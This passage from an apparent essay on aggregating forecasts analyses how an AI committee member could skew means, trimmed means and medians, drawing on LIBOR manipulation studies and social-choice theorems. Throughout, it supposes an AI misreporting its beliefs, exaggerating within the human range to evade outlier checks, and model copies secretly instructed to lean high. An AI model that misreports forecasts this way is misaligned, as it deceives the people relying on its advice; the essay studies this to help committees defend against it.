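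Theoretical guarantees for learned weights don't close this gap. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024), a doctoral thesis on forming beliefs with limited information, proves a "no-regret" guarantee for a way of learning the weights in a log pool. In general, such a guarantee means that the method does almost as well over a long run of questions as the best choice in hindsight. Because the guarantee covers only the total, a committee that cares about one particular port can still do badly on that question even when the method does well overall.

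Groups also push aggregates away from 50 percent to correct for the hedging that remains after averaging. Neyman derives a suggested strength for this correction from the number of experts. In the log pool, multiplying the aggregate's log odds by 1.5 is the same as multiplying every member's weight by 1.5, so the weights no longer add up to one. This raises the AI's weight from a ninth to a sixth. With reports limited to between 1 and 99 percent, the AI can then move the port forecast by 20.1 points instead of 18.6.

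That increase is small because the port forecast is already some way from 50 percent, and the correction spreads numbers apart near the middle of the scale but squeezes them together as they approach 0. If the eight humans had averaged 50 percent, applying the same multiplier to the mean would have raised the AI's reach from 11.1 points to 16.6.

The correction can work against an AI with the conviction motive. In the port example, it lowers the honest mean from 24 to 15, further from the AI's belief of 30. Even a report of 100 raises the corrected figure only to 24.1. An AI that knows about the correction and wants the published number to match its belief therefore has reason to exaggerate as much as the scale allows.

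### Why a discarded report still counts

The natural defence seems to be trimming, where the committee drops the highest and lowest reports before averaging. An AI that reports 100 would then appear to have no effect on the average.

Dropping the highest and lowest reports does not stop the AI from moving the average. In the port panel, if the AI reports 100, the rule drops that 100 and the human 10, and averages the humans from 12 to 41, which gives 25.1. If the AI reports 0, the rule drops the 0 and the human 41, and averages the humans from 10 to 35, which gives 20.7. The AI's number is left out of both averages, but it fills one of the two dropped places and so determines whether the 10 or the 41 is dropped with it.

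The general formula follows from the same reasoning. Sort the n − 1 human reports from h(1), the lowest, to h(n−1), the highest, and drop k reports at each end. A very high AI report fills one of the k places at the top, so the rule averages the humans from h(k+1) to h(n−k). A very low one fills a place at the bottom, and the rule averages the humans from h(k) to h(n−k−1). The two groups have all their members in common except h(n−k), which appears only in the first, and h(k), which appears only in the second. Each is an average of n − 2k numbers, so for k of at least 1

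reach = (h(n−k) − h(k)) / (n − 2k)

For the port panel this works out as follows, with the plain mean in the first row for comparison.

| Dropped at each end (k) | Lowest aggregate | Aggregate with an honest 30 | Highest aggregate | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.7 | 24.0 | 31.8 | 11.1 |
| 1 | 20.7 | 23.6 | 25.1 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 20.0 | 23.6 | 24.6 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 4.0 |

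Dropping the first pair of reports gives nearly all the benefit. Reach then rises slightly before falling again at k = 4, where only one report remains and the trimmed mean is the median. Trimming more brings h(n−k) and h(k) closer together, which reduces reach, but it also divides the difference between them among fewer reports, which increases reach. If the human reports were evenly spaced, the two effects would cancel exactly and reach would equal the spacing for every k. The port reports are nearly evenly spaced, about 4.4 points apart on average, so the last column hardly changes.

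Trimming more reports helps when most members agree and a few are far out, as in a typical bell-shaped spread of opinion, but it can increase the AI's reach when the panel has split into two camps. Suppose the four highest human reports were each 40 points higher, so that they ran from 64 to 81. Dropping one report at each end would then give the AI a reach of 10.1 points. Dropping four would give it 44, because the one remaining report would be the highest in the low camp if the AI reported very low, and the lowest in the high camp if it reported very high.

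Trimming makes the AI's influence on the average depend on how far apart the humans' forecasts are, instead of on the scale as under the mean rule. If the humans all agree, the AI can't move the trimmed mean.

Trimming also limits how far the AI needs to exaggerate. With one report dropped at each end, reporting 41 raises the aggregate as much as any higher number would. With two dropped at each end, 35 is enough. An AI that understands the rule never needs to report a number outside the human range, so a committee that watches only for outliers will miss the misreport.

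Whether a 4.4-point shift matters depends on how the committee uses the forecast. Suppose it will buy strike insurance if the figure is 25 percent or more. With one report dropped at each end, an honest report from the AI gives a figure of 23.6, and the committee doesn't buy. If the AI instead reports 40, just below the highest human report, the figure rises to 25.0 and the committee buys. With two or more dropped at each end, no report from the AI can bring the figure to 25. So k = 2 is the safer rule for this decision, even though the AI can move the figure slightly more under it.

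### How banks set LIBOR

The best evidence on trimming from a real panel comes from LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate. Lenders and traders wrote this published benchmark interest rate into their contracts so that payments would follow the cost of borrowing. Contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars depended on LIBOR and similar rates. LIBOR was phased out in 2023, according to the financial news service IFR.

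*Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?* (Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam, 2012) describes how the rates were set each day. The British Bankers' Association kept a panel of banks for each of ten currencies. Shortly after 11 a.m. on every London business day, each bank on a panel submitted the rate at which it thought it could borrow from other banks for each of fifteen loan lengths, whether or not it had borrowed anything. Thomson Reuters, the calculation agent, dropped roughly the top and bottom quarter of the submissions, averaged the rest and published the result by midday.

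The number of reports dropped from each end depended on the size of the panel. It was one for six or seven banks, two for eight to ten, and four for fifteen to eighteen. Until February 2011, 16 banks reported for dollar LIBOR, and the published rate was the average of the middle eight, according to *Barclays fined £59.5 million for significant failings in relation to LIBOR* (2012), a notice from the FSA, then Britain's financial regulator.

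Euribor, the equivalent for the euro, had a much larger panel and dropped only the highest and lowest 15 percent of submissions. It is also the closer match to a forecasting panel, because its banks all estimated the same thing, the rate that one sound bank would offer another. LIBOR banks each estimated their own borrowing costs, which really did differ from bank to bank.

Panel banks had a direct financial stake in the rate because they also held contracts whose value rose or fell with it. Eisl and colleagues cite a calculation by Deutsche Bank that in September 2008 it stood to make or lose 68 million euros for every basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) the benchmarks moved. In a crisis, banks also had a reason to report low borrowing costs whatever contracts they held, because admitting to high ones made them look weak.

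Misreporting in LIBOR was hard to identify because there was seldom only one honest answer. In *R v Hayes; R v Palombo* (2025), the UK Supreme Court described a LIBOR submission as a matter of opinion, usually a choice from a range of rates that could all pass as true answers. Tom Hayes, a trader, admitted asking colleagues to choose rates within that range that suited his trades, but denied asking for any they didn't believe to be a true answer. The court quashed his conviction because the trial judge had told the jury that a submission influenced by trading advantage could not, as a matter of law, be honest, when its honesty was a question of fact for the jury. The court added that there had been ample evidence on which a properly directed jury could have convicted him.

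An AI whose forecast varies from run to run is in a similar position. If its forecasts for the port range from 25 to 35 percent and its owner always submits 35, no single run can show that the report is false, but the choice raises the mean by about half a percentage point every time.

### What one bank could do

Eisl and colleagues used the actual submissions for three-month loans on 1,895 days from January 2005 to June 2012 to calculate how far one bank could have moved each day's rate. For each day, they raised the lowest submission to equal the highest and recalculated the rate.

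The Australian dollar rate for 29 June 2012 shows how one report can move a trimmed average. The seven banks reported 3.90, 3.99, 4.00, 4.00, 4.01, 4.02 and 4.03 percent. Dropping the lowest and highest and averaging the other five gave 4.004 percent. Had the bank at 3.90 reported 4.03 instead, the rule would have dropped the 3.99 and one of the two 4.03s, and the rate would have been 4.012 percent. The misreport would have raised the rate by 0.8 basis points, although neither the bank's true number nor its false one would have counted towards the average.

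This change matches the reach formula. The other six banks' reports run from 3.99 to 4.03 percent, and a fifth of that difference is 0.008 percentage points. The lowest bank's report already makes the rate as low as that bank can make it, so moving the report to the top raises the rate by the full 0.008 points.

On a single day, a misreport can move the rate much further in one direction than the other. With the same seven numbers, the trimming excluded the only report of 3.90. If the bank at 4.03 had also reported 3.90, the rule would have kept one of the two, and the rate would have dropped by 2.4 basis points, three times as far. Averaged over the whole period, though, Eisl and colleagues found almost no difference between pushing the rate up and pushing it down.

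The next table gives their averages, in basis points, for one bank and for three banks acting together. The panel sizes are from June 2012. For most of the period, the Australian panel had eight banks and the US dollar panel had sixteen.

| Rate and panel size | One bank: mean | One bank: trimmed mean | One bank: median | Three banks: mean | Three banks: trimmed mean | Three banks: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
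| Australian dollar LIBOR, 7 | 1.46 | 1.13 | 0.98 | 3.28 | 3.47 | 3.82 |
| US dollar LIBOR, 18 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 1.88 | 1.50 | 1.14 |
| Euribor, 43 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

So a single bank could move a trimmed mean in practice as well as in theory. At 68 million euros per basis point, even a shift of 0.45 basis points is worth about 30 million euros.

Panel size made the biggest difference. A single bank had less than a sixth as much influence on Euribor as on the Australian rate, because Euribor averaged many more reports. This was true even though the gap between the highest and lowest submissions was wider for Euribor, averaging 15.9 basis points against 11.6 for Australian dollars and 12.4 for US dollars.

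Disagreement among the banks also increased how far they could move the rate, as the formula predicts. Before July 2007, three banks together could have moved the US dollar rate by 0.16 basis points on average. From then on, with the financial crisis under way and the banks' submissions far apart, they could have moved it by 2.15 basis points. Likewise, an AI should be able to move a committee's trimmed mean most on the questions where the humans disagree most, which are often the ones where they most want its advice.

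The comparison between the mean and the trimmed mean understates the benefit of trimming, because Eisl and colleagues never let the false report go above the highest genuine one. Under a trimmed mean that restriction makes no difference, since a higher number would have had no extra effect, but under a plain mean it excludes the most damaging reports. *Can Euribor be fixed?* (Herrera, Climent and colleagues, 2020) mentions quotes of between 44 and 55.5 percent that a bank submitted to Euribor on two days in 2004 and 2006, apparently by mistake. In a plain average of 50 banks, a quote of 44 percent would have raised the rate by roughly 80 basis points. Trimming limited its effect to that of any other high quote.

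A median limits a single member's influence even more tightly. Eisl and colleagues report that switching to one would have cut one bank's influence by about a third, but the reduction varied widely by rate. It was 13 percent for the Australian rate, 40 percent for the US dollar rate and 52 percent for Euribor.

They also tried publishing one of the untrimmed reports, drawn at random each day. The average of these draws is the trimmed mean, so a manipulator gains just as much in the long run, though the gain varies more from day to day. Their figures for one bank, 1.11, 0.49 and 0.18 basis points, support this. An NYU Stern press release, *New Research Proposes a New Method to Set LIBOR Rates*, described the random draw as making manipulation worse, which the averages don't support.

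### How firm the figures are

The basis-point figures above come from the January 2013 revision of a working paper. The journal version, *The Manipulation Potential of Libor and Euribor* (Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam, 2017), keeps the main conclusion that other ways of computing the rate could significantly reduce the effect of manipulation. Herrera and colleagues applied a similar method to Euribor data from 2004 to 2018. They found that one bank could move the three-month rate by 0.16 basis points under the trimmed mean and 0.07 under the median, close to the working paper's 0.17 and 0.08, and they describe their results as in line with the 2017 version. There is no similar check on the two LIBOR rows, but the arithmetic is simple enough that a large error seems unlikely.

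Herrera and colleagues' longer period also includes the years when banks were leaving the Euribor panel, which shrank from almost 50 members to 20. One bank's average influence rose from 0.04 basis points before the crisis to 0.15 after mid-2014, even though markets were calm in both periods. Herrera and colleagues attribute this to the smaller panel. That can't be the whole explanation, because halving a panel should only about double each member's influence if the spread of reports stays the same. The remaining banks' reports had probably become more spread out as well.

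They are less keen on the median than Eisl and colleagues are. Using it would have changed the published three-month rate by 0.26 basis points on an average day, a larger change than a single manipulating bank could have caused under the old rule. That is a serious objection for a benchmark written into existing contracts, but a committee choosing a pooling rule for a new question has no such contracts to disrupt.

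Both studies share a weakness: they treat the recorded submissions as the starting point. Some of those submissions were false, as the fines showed, and it is nearly impossible to tell which ones from the numbers alone. The results therefore measure how far one more misreport could have moved the rate on a given day, not how far the published rates were from the truth.

### Several members acting together

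Three banks could usually move a trimmed rate slightly more than three times as far as one. They could also defeat the safeguards in the small Australian panel of eight banks. The trimming rule there dropped two submissions at each end, so at least one of three false reports stayed in the average. The median did worst in that panel, because once three of the eight banks have moved to the top, the middle of the list is close to the highest honest report.

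Banks had to conspire to skew their reports in the same direction, which left emails and phone calls for investigators to find. Copies of one AI model can do it without communicating. If a committee includes three copies and the supplier has secretly instructed them all to lean high, all three will overstate their estimates on the same question.

Suppose the port panel has eleven members, its eight humans and three such copies. Under the mean rule, the copies have a joint reach of 27.3 points. Dropping one report at each end lowers it only to 25.7, and dropping two lowers it to 22.0. It falls sharply, to 13.6, only when the panel drops three at each end, one for every copy. Dropping more than three doesn't reduce it further. A committee that trims therefore needs to know how many of its members run on the same model, and to drop at least that many reports from each end.

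## When a median resists exaggeration, and when it does not

On the port panel, the AI can shift the median by up to four points, only slightly less than it can shift a trimmed mean. The better argument for the median is that an AI that wants the aggregate near its own belief can't gain by misreporting that belief. This argument is sound, but people can easily rely on it where it doesn't apply.

### Why an honest report does best

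The eight human reports are 10, 12, 15, 20, 24, 29, 35 and 41, so the middle two are 20 and 24. The AI's report brings the total to nine, and the aggregate is the median, which is the fifth-lowest report.

- If the AI reports 20 or less, the fifth number is 20.
- If the AI reports 24 or more, the fifth number is 24.
- If the AI reports something in between, its own report is the fifth number.

The AI can therefore move the median only to values from 20 to 24. If it believes 30, the closest it can get is 24, and an honest report of 30 achieves that. The report of 84 that brought the mean to exactly 30 also gives a median of 24, so exaggerating gains nothing. If the AI believes 22, an honest report makes the median 22, and if it believes 5, an honest report gives 20, again the closest it can get. The median equals the AI's report when that report falls between the two middle human forecasts,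 and otherwise equals the nearer of those two forecasts, so no other report can bring the median closer to the AI's belief than an honest one does.

The same steps work for any human reports, so under the median the AI gains nothing from knowing or estimating them. Under the mean rule, it had to estimate the others' average to work out how far to exaggerate.

The proof also holds if the AI dislikes errors in one direction more than errors in the other. It requires only single-peaked preferences, meaning the AI has one favourite value for the aggregate and likes the aggregate less the further it moves from that value in either direction.

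The median's resistance to exaggeration requires an odd number of members. With an even number, the usual convention is to average the two middle reports, as *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) does when pooling language models' forecasts. This brings back a little of the incentive to exaggerate that exists with the mean. Suppose the human at 41 leaves the panel and the AI believes 21. An honest report puts 20 and 21 in the middle, for an aggregate of 20.5, but a report of 22 gives exactly 21. Dietrich and List mention two other conventions, always taking the lower middle report or choosing between the two at random. Either would remove the incentive, though always taking the lower one tilts the forecasts slightly downwards.

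### Phantom votes

In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin identified all the rules that share this property. Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo (2011), in *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money*, restate his theorem for rules that treat all members alike and keep the aggregate between the lowest and highest reports. Such a rule is strategyproof for members with single-peaked preferences if and only if it has the form

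aggregate = median(r₁, …, rₙ, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

where r₁ to rₙ are the reports and a₁ to aₙ₋₁ are numbers that the committee fixes in advance. These fixed numbers are "phantom" votes, because they count like reports although nobody casts them. With nine members there are eight phantoms, so the aggregate is the ninth of seventeen numbers. The next table shows what different phantoms do to the port forecast.

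| Position of the eight phantoms | Resulting rule | Aggregate with an honest 30 | Aggregates the AI can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four at 0, four at 100 | Middle report | 24 | 20 to 24 |
| Six at 0, two at 100 | Third-lowest report | 15 | 12 to 15 |
| All eight at 0 | Lowest report | 10 | 0 to 10 |
| Evenly spread, from 11.1 to 88.9 | No simpler description | 30 | 29 to 33.3 |

The ordinary median is the case of Moulin's formula in which equal numbers of phantoms at the two ends cancel out. The formula does not cover the plain mean or a trimmed mean that averages several reports, so under either of these rules some member will sometimes have a reason to misreport.

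Being strategyproof doesn't make a rule good. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) notes that the theorem allows n + 1 phantoms if the aggregate may fall outside the range of the reports. With nine members and ten phantoms at 15 percent, the median is always 15 percent, so nobody has a reason to lie because no report can change the result.

### A definition without preferences

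Moulin's theorem is based on what the members want, whereas Dietrich and List define manipulation in terms of what members believe. In their definition, a member has an opportunity to manipulate the group's answer to a question if an honest report would leave the aggregate different from the member's belief and some false report would move the aggregate towards that belief.

Their Theorem 2 shows that a rule that accepts every consistent set of reports must meet two conditions to prevent such opportunities. Issuewise independence requires the aggregate for each question to depend only on the reports on that question. Reinforcement monotonicity requires the aggregate to stay the same when a member changes its report to match the aggregate.

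The mean fails the monotonicity condition. With an honest 30 from the AI, the port panel's mean is 24.0. If the AI switches to 24, the mean drops to 23.3. The condition matters because an AI that really believed 24 could raise the mean from 23.3 to 24.0, matching its belief, by claiming 30. Under the median, the aggregate stays at 24 when the AI switches from 30 to 24.

These two conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The aggregate must also not change when a report moves closer to it, and when a member whose report equals the aggregate changes that report, the aggregate must move no further than the report does. The median meets all of these conditions, as does any rule that always picks the report at a fixed rank, such as the third-lowest.

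Dietrich and List (2023) argue in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation* that to exploit an opportunity to manipulate, a member must know enough about the other reports, be able to work out the best lie, and be willing to tell it. They find this somewhat reassuring. It is less reassuring when the member is an AI with the other reports in its prompt, because the arithmetic is then trivial and only its willingness to lie is in doubt.

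A committee that adopts the median to stop one AI from distorting its forecast is relying on five assumptions:

- The AI wants the aggregate to match its belief.
- The humans in the middle of the panel roughly agree.
- The AI has only one report.
- The human reports don't depend on the AI's.
- The committee is asking a single question.

### An AI with a stake

Suppose the AI belongs to the port's operator, which wants a low forecast. The AI believes 30 but reports 0. This lowers the median from 24 to 20, while it would lower the mean only from 24.0 to 20.7. Any report of 20 or less would lower the median by the same amount, and one of the humans honestly reported 20.

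This doesn't contradict Moulin's theorem, under which members can't gain by misstating what they want. The operator wants 0, so the theorem implies only that the AI can't gain by misstating that aim. That doesn't help the committee, which needs to know what the AI believes. The lie doesn't count as manipulation under Dietrich and List's definition either, because it moves the aggregate away from what the AI believes.

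The median does much better against a stake in the other direction. An insurer's AI that believes 30 and wants a high forecast can't raise the median, because its honest report is already above 24. It could have raised the mean by 7.8 points. An AI's stake can therefore affect the median only when its belief and its interest lie on opposite sides of the panel's middle, or when its belief falls between those of the two middle humans. This means the median protects well against an AI that overstates a view it already holds, but does little to stop one that reverses its view.

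When a member's preferences over forecasts aren't single-peaked, the member may do better by not asking for the forecast it most wants. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) points out that real preferences need not be single-peaked, and studies how much a member must know about the others to manipulate safely when they aren't. Suppose the committee will hire a mediator if the forecast is 30 or more, do nothing if it is 20 or less, and otherwise order a study at the expense of the AI's owner. The owner most wants the mediator and least wants the study. If the AI asks for 40, the median is 24 and the committee orders the study. If the AI asks for 0, the median is 20 and the committee does nothing, which the owner prefers. Committees often act on thresholds like these, so the exception is probably not rare.

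### A split panel

Now suppose four humans report 10 and four report 60. The two middle human reports are 10 and 60, so one AI can place the median anywhere between them. It can therefore move the median by up to 50 points, compared with 11.1 points for the mean.

The median is still strategyproof here, so if an AI with the conviction motive believes 30, it will report 30, and the aggregate will be 30. But the AI alone has then determined that number, while the committee thinks it has pooled nine opinions. An AI with a stake can choose the result, and if it reports 60, it looks like another member of the high camp.

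Splits like this can arise when half a panel has seen a news story that the other half missed, or when two schools of thought use different models. The committee can easily check for a split by looking at the gap between the two middle human reports, which is the range over which the AI can move the median. If that gap is wide, the median is a bad summary of the panel whether or not the AI is honest, and it would be better to find out why the humans disagree.

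Evenly spread phantoms offer a partial remedy. They keep the rule strategyproof and limit any member's influence to 100/n points, the same as under the mean. On the split panel, the AI could then move the aggregate only between 44.4 and 55.6. Another reason to favour this version is that it is proportional, meaning that if everyone reports either 0 or 100, the aggregate equals the percentage who report 100. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) cites a proof that no other continuous, strategyproof rule that treats members alike has this property.

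The drawback is that this rule pulls the aggregate towards the middle of the scale. On the original port panel, it gives 30, well above the ordinary median of 24. The problem is worse for rare events, because if all nine reports are below 11 percent, every phantom lies above them and the aggregate is the highest report. A panel that forecasts dam failures would then adopt the number given by its most alarmed member.

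### Copies, and humans who follow the AI

Todo and colleagues study what happens when one participant can submit several reports, for instance by opening extra accounts. In their example, three people want a facility at positions 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and the median puts it at 2. If the person at 1 adds two false identities that also report 1, the median moves to 1.

An AI supplier can do the same by placing several copies of a model on one panel. The next table shows the effect of adding copies to the eight humans on the port panel.

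| AI copies | Lowest and highest median | Reach, median rule | Reach, mean rule | Median if every copy honestly reports 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 24 | 4 | 11.1 | 24 |
| 3 | 15 to 29 | 14 | 27.3 | 29 |
| 5 | 12 to 35 | 23 | 38.5 | 30 |
| 7 | 10 to 41 | 31 | 46.7 | 30 |
| 9 | 0 to 100 | 100 | 52.9 | 30 |

As long as the copies are a minority, they can't push the median outside the range of the human reports. Once they are a majority, they control it completely, whereas the humans would still have some influence on a mean.

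The last column shows that copies change the forecast even when they are honest. Going from one copy to three raises the median from 24 to 29. Copies that share a belief and want the aggregate to match it can't improve on honesty by coordinating their reports. This is because, as *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* explains, with single-peaked preferences every rule that resists manipulation by individuals also resists manipulation by groups. The copies' advantage comes from their number, so tests that look for false reports would miss it.

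Giving one AI three times a human's weight has the same effect as adding two copies of it, so the weighted median in the earlier recency-weighted example was also 29. On a platform that gives more weight to recent reports, a program that updates every hour may gain more influence than people who update once a month.

Todo and colleagues also show which rules withstand extra identities. Any such rule that treats all reports alike and stays within their range must put every phantom at the same fixed number. The aggregate is then that number if it lies between the lowest and highest reports, and otherwise the report closest to it. With the phantoms at 25, the port forecast would be 25 whatever the AI did, but it would also be 25 for almost any other set of human reports, so a committee would learn very little from it. Counting all copies of one model as a single member is far more practical.

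Humans who have seen the AI's number can act as partial copies of the AI. If each of the eight humans moved a fifth of the way towards its number, an AI that believed 30 would get a median of 25.2 by honestly reporting 30, and a median of 30 by reporting 54. The proof for the median fails in this case because it assumes that the AI's report doesn't change the human reports.

### Linked questions

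The example of the three economists already showed that medians can contradict each other. The full estimates are as follows.

| | Output per worker (thousand euros) | Workers (millions) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |

Averages don't solve the problem, since the average output and workforce multiply to 3,090 billion while the average GDP estimate is about 3,016 billion. Dietrich and List prove in their Theorem 3 that no clever rule can solve it without giving something up. The theorem applies when a constraint ties together at least three quantities, as output times workers equals GDP does here. In such cases, no rule that rules out manipulation can do all of the following:

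- accept any consistent set of estimates from each member
- always produce a consistent set of group estimates
- treat all members alike
- treat two rival sets of estimates evenly when the group is divided between them.

They suggest a partial solution, in which the committee takes medians only for the basic quantities, here output per worker and the number of workers, and calculates the rest from them. The group's GDP forecast is then 106 thousand times 26 million, or 2,756 billion. Nobody can pull the group's figure for either basic quantity towards their own belief by misreporting that belief.

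But an expert can still manipulate the calculated quantity. Suppose Expert 2 cares only about GDP, which she puts at 3,393 billion. If she claims an output per worker of 120 instead of 87, the median output per worker rises to 116 and the GDP forecast rises to 3,016 billion, much closer to her belief. To do this, she overstates output per worker even though she thinks the others have already overestimated it. An AI asked for linked figures could do the same, and anyone who checked only its GDP estimate would see nothing wrong.

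The same difficulty affects probabilities when there are more than two possible outcomes. Suppose three members forecast whether a strike will close the port for more than a week, for a week or less, or not at all.

| | No closure | A week or less | More than a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Member B | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Member C | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Median | 60 | 10 | 10 |

The medians add up to 80 percent. An obvious fix is to scale them up to 100, which gives 75, 12.5 and 12.5. But each figure then depends on the reports about the other outcomes, which breaks issuewise independence. Member A, who puts "no closure" at 60, can move the forecast to that figure by reporting 40, 30 and 30. The medians become 60, 30 and 10, which add up to 100 and need no scaling, so the forecast for "no closure" falls from 75 to 60.

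Dietrich and List show in their 2023 paper that when a forecast covers more than a single event and its opposite, any rule that prevents manipulation and respects unanimous forecasts must make one member a dictator. Their proof uses the fact that a rule without opportunities to manipulate must treat each event separately. By an older theorem, the only coherent rules that do this and respect a unanimous probability of zero are weighted averages. A weighted average satisfies the monotonicity condition only if one member has all the weight.

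### Whole distributions

Despite this result, a median can still partly resist exaggeration when the outcomes have a natural order, such as the number of days the port stays closed. The committee can then pool cumulative probabilities. For each number of days, every member states the probability that the closure will last no longer than that, and the committee takes the median. Laraki and Varloot (2021), in *Level-Strategyproof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, call this the middlemost-cumulative rule.

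In the port example, the three members put the probability of no closure at 60, 60 and 80 percent, so the median is 60. They put the probability of no closure or a closure of at most a week at 70, 90 and 90 percent, so the median is 90. The group forecast is therefore 60 percent for no closure, 30 percent for a closure of at most a week and 10 percent for a longer one, which adds up to 100 without scaling. The method always gives a coherent forecast because each member's cumulative probabilities never fall as the number of days rises, so the medians can't fall either.

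Laraki and Varloot call a rule level-strategyproof if, at every threshold, no member can bring the group's cumulative probability closer to its own by misreporting. The median rule has this property because the one-question proof applies separately at each threshold. A member who wants the group's whole curve close to its own therefore does best by reporting honestly, under many ways of measuring the distance between curves. Laraki and Varloot have in mind scales such as the severity of a volcanic eruption, where a decision usually depends on whether the outcome crosses some level.

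The guarantee covers thresholds but not the ranges between them. Member C believes a closure of a week or less has a 10 percent chance, but the group's figure is 30. If C reports 80, 0 and 20 instead of 80, 10 and 10, the median for "at most a week" drops from 90 to 80, and the group's figure for a short closure falls from 30 to 20. C has moved that figure towards its belief by making the forecast for longer closures worse. A committee should therefore use this method for questions like "Will it last more than a week?" and be more careful with questions about a particular range.

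The median curve can also hide disagreement. If two experts are certain of one outcome and a third is certain of another, the group forecast assigns 100 percent to the majority's outcome. Laraki and Varloot's alternative, the proportional-cumulative rule, uses evenly spread phantoms at every threshold and would assign two thirds to the majority's outcome and one third to the other. It is also level-strategyproof and allows members to have different weights.

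### What the median costs in accuracy

If everyone is honest, the choice between a median and a mean depends on the kind of errors members make. For nine forecasters with independent, bell-shaped errors, the median's error variance is about 50 percent larger than the mean's, because the median makes less use of the reports away from the middle. If a few members are occasionally wildly wrong, the median can be more accurate.

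When members share most of their errors, the choice between the median and the mean matters much less, since neither removes a shared error. Spiro measured a correlation of 0.77 between language models. If the nine forecasters had that correlation because of one error common to them all, and their individual errors were normally distributed, the median's variance would be less than 2 percent larger than the mean's. At a correlation of 0.2, it would be about 15 percent larger.

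An experiment with coin jars gives a direct comparison for people. In *Aggregation mechanisms for crowd predictions*, Palan, Huber and Senninger (2019) put 144 students in Innsbruck into groups of eight. Each student handled four jars of coins, worth between 22.35 and 29.26 euros, for 15 seconds each and estimated their value. The researchers then gave group members different amounts of information. For each jar, two students learned nothing more, two learned the value of its one-euro coins, two learned the value of its one-euro and 20-cent coins, and two learned the value of its one-euro, 20-cent and 5-cent coins. All eight then estimated again, earning 20 cents for an estimate within 5 percent of the truth and less for estimates within 15 or 25 percent.

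The students guessed too low, by an average of 7.09 euros before receiving the information and 3.94 euros afterwards, for jars worth 25 euros on average. In the first round after they received it, the median estimate was about 15 percent below the true value. In the published results, the arithmetic mean was about 19 percent below and the geometric mean, which averages logarithms, was about 17 percent below.

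Those two figures can't both be right, because the arithmetic mean of a set of positive numbers is never lower than their geometric mean. The labels are probably swapped, which would also fit the average shortfall of 3.94 euros better. If so, the arithmetic mean was about 17 percent too low, and the median's lead of two percentage points could easily be chance (p = 0.23). With the labels as printed, the lead is four points and just reaches the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.045).

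Even that lead may not mean that medians are more accurate in general. Nearly everyone guessed too low, so any method that gave a higher number looked better. Palan and colleagues raise this concern about their main finding, that prices in a market where the students traded the jars came closer to the truth than either kind of average, but the concern applies equally to the median.

When all the forecasts come from AI systems, the mean and the median seem to perform about equally well. Alur and colleagues pooled ten forecasts from their AI system, and the average squared error was 0.1140 for the mean and 0.1138 for the median. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) pooled seven AI forecasts of investment returns, and the mean missed by 15.15 percentage points on average and the median by 15.13. That pool was no better than a forecast of no change, though, so there was little accuracy for either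 rule to lose. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) pooled forecasts from 15 language models and found that two methods that had learned from earlier questions how to combine them were more accurate than either the mean or the median. A committee with a record of its members' forecasts may therefore gain more by weighting them well than by choosing between the mean and the median.

One would expect the near-ties if AI forecasts of the same question mostly err in the same direction. The coin-jar experiment is probably a better guide for a panel of eight humans and one AI, and it gives no reason to expect that using a median would reduce accuracy much on an average question.

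The median's drawback appears mainly when one member knows something decisive. When the AI had read the union's announcement and honestly reported 99.99 percent, the mean rose only to 31.8. The median would stay at 24, the same as if the AI had reported 30. A committee that uses the median therefore needs a way for members with strong evidence to share it while the others can still revise their forecasts.

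## What happens when the human experts exaggerate too

An AI that believes 30 can bring the port panel's mean to exactly 30 by reporting 84, if the humans report honestly. But the mean rule gives the humans the same reason to exaggerate. Six of the eight believe less than 30 and want to pull the forecast down, while the other two want to push it higher. Suppose all nine members have the conviction motive and each chooses a report with the others' reports in mind.

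### Where the reports settle

A set of reports is a Nash equilibrium if no member can bring the aggregate closer to its own belief by changing only its own report. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* that the mean rule always has one, with equal or unequal weights. In equilibrium, if the members' beliefs all differ, at most one member reports a number strictly between 0 and 100, and everyone else reports 0 or 100.

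A member who reports 60 could still go higher or lower, so she will stay at 60 only if the aggregate already equals her belief. Two members with different beliefs therefore can't both report numbers between the ends of the scale, because the aggregate would have to equal both beliefs.

On the port panel, the equilibrium looks like this.

| | Six humans (10, 12, 15, 20, 24, 29) | AI (30) | Two humans (35, 41) | Mean |
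|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | their beliefs | 30 | their beliefs | 24.0 |
| Equilibrium reports | 0 each | 70 | 100 each | 30.0 |

The six humans reporting 0 want a lower forecast and the two reporting 100 want a higher one, but reports can't go below 0 or above 100. The forecast is already at the AI's target, so nobody has a reason to change their report.

Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi (2024), in *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules*, study a group that divides its common money between two possible outcomes according to the aggregate probability. Everyone wants the money to grow, but they disagree about the odds. In equilibrium, the mean of the n reports equals the median of the n true beliefs and the n − 1 fixed numbers 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n. For the group of nine, the fixed numbers run from 11.1 to 88.9 percent, and the median of all seventeen values is 30 percent, so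 the mean report is also 30 percent. According to Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Renault and Trannoy had already worked out the equilibrium for simple averaging in 2005.

The fixed numbers are the same evenly spread phantom votes that gave 30 from honest reports. A committee could therefore use a strategyproof rule to get the same forecast and also see everyone's real beliefs. Under the mean rule, it sees six 0s, one 70 and two 100s. If it then stopped trusting the mean and took the median of those reports, its forecast would be 0.

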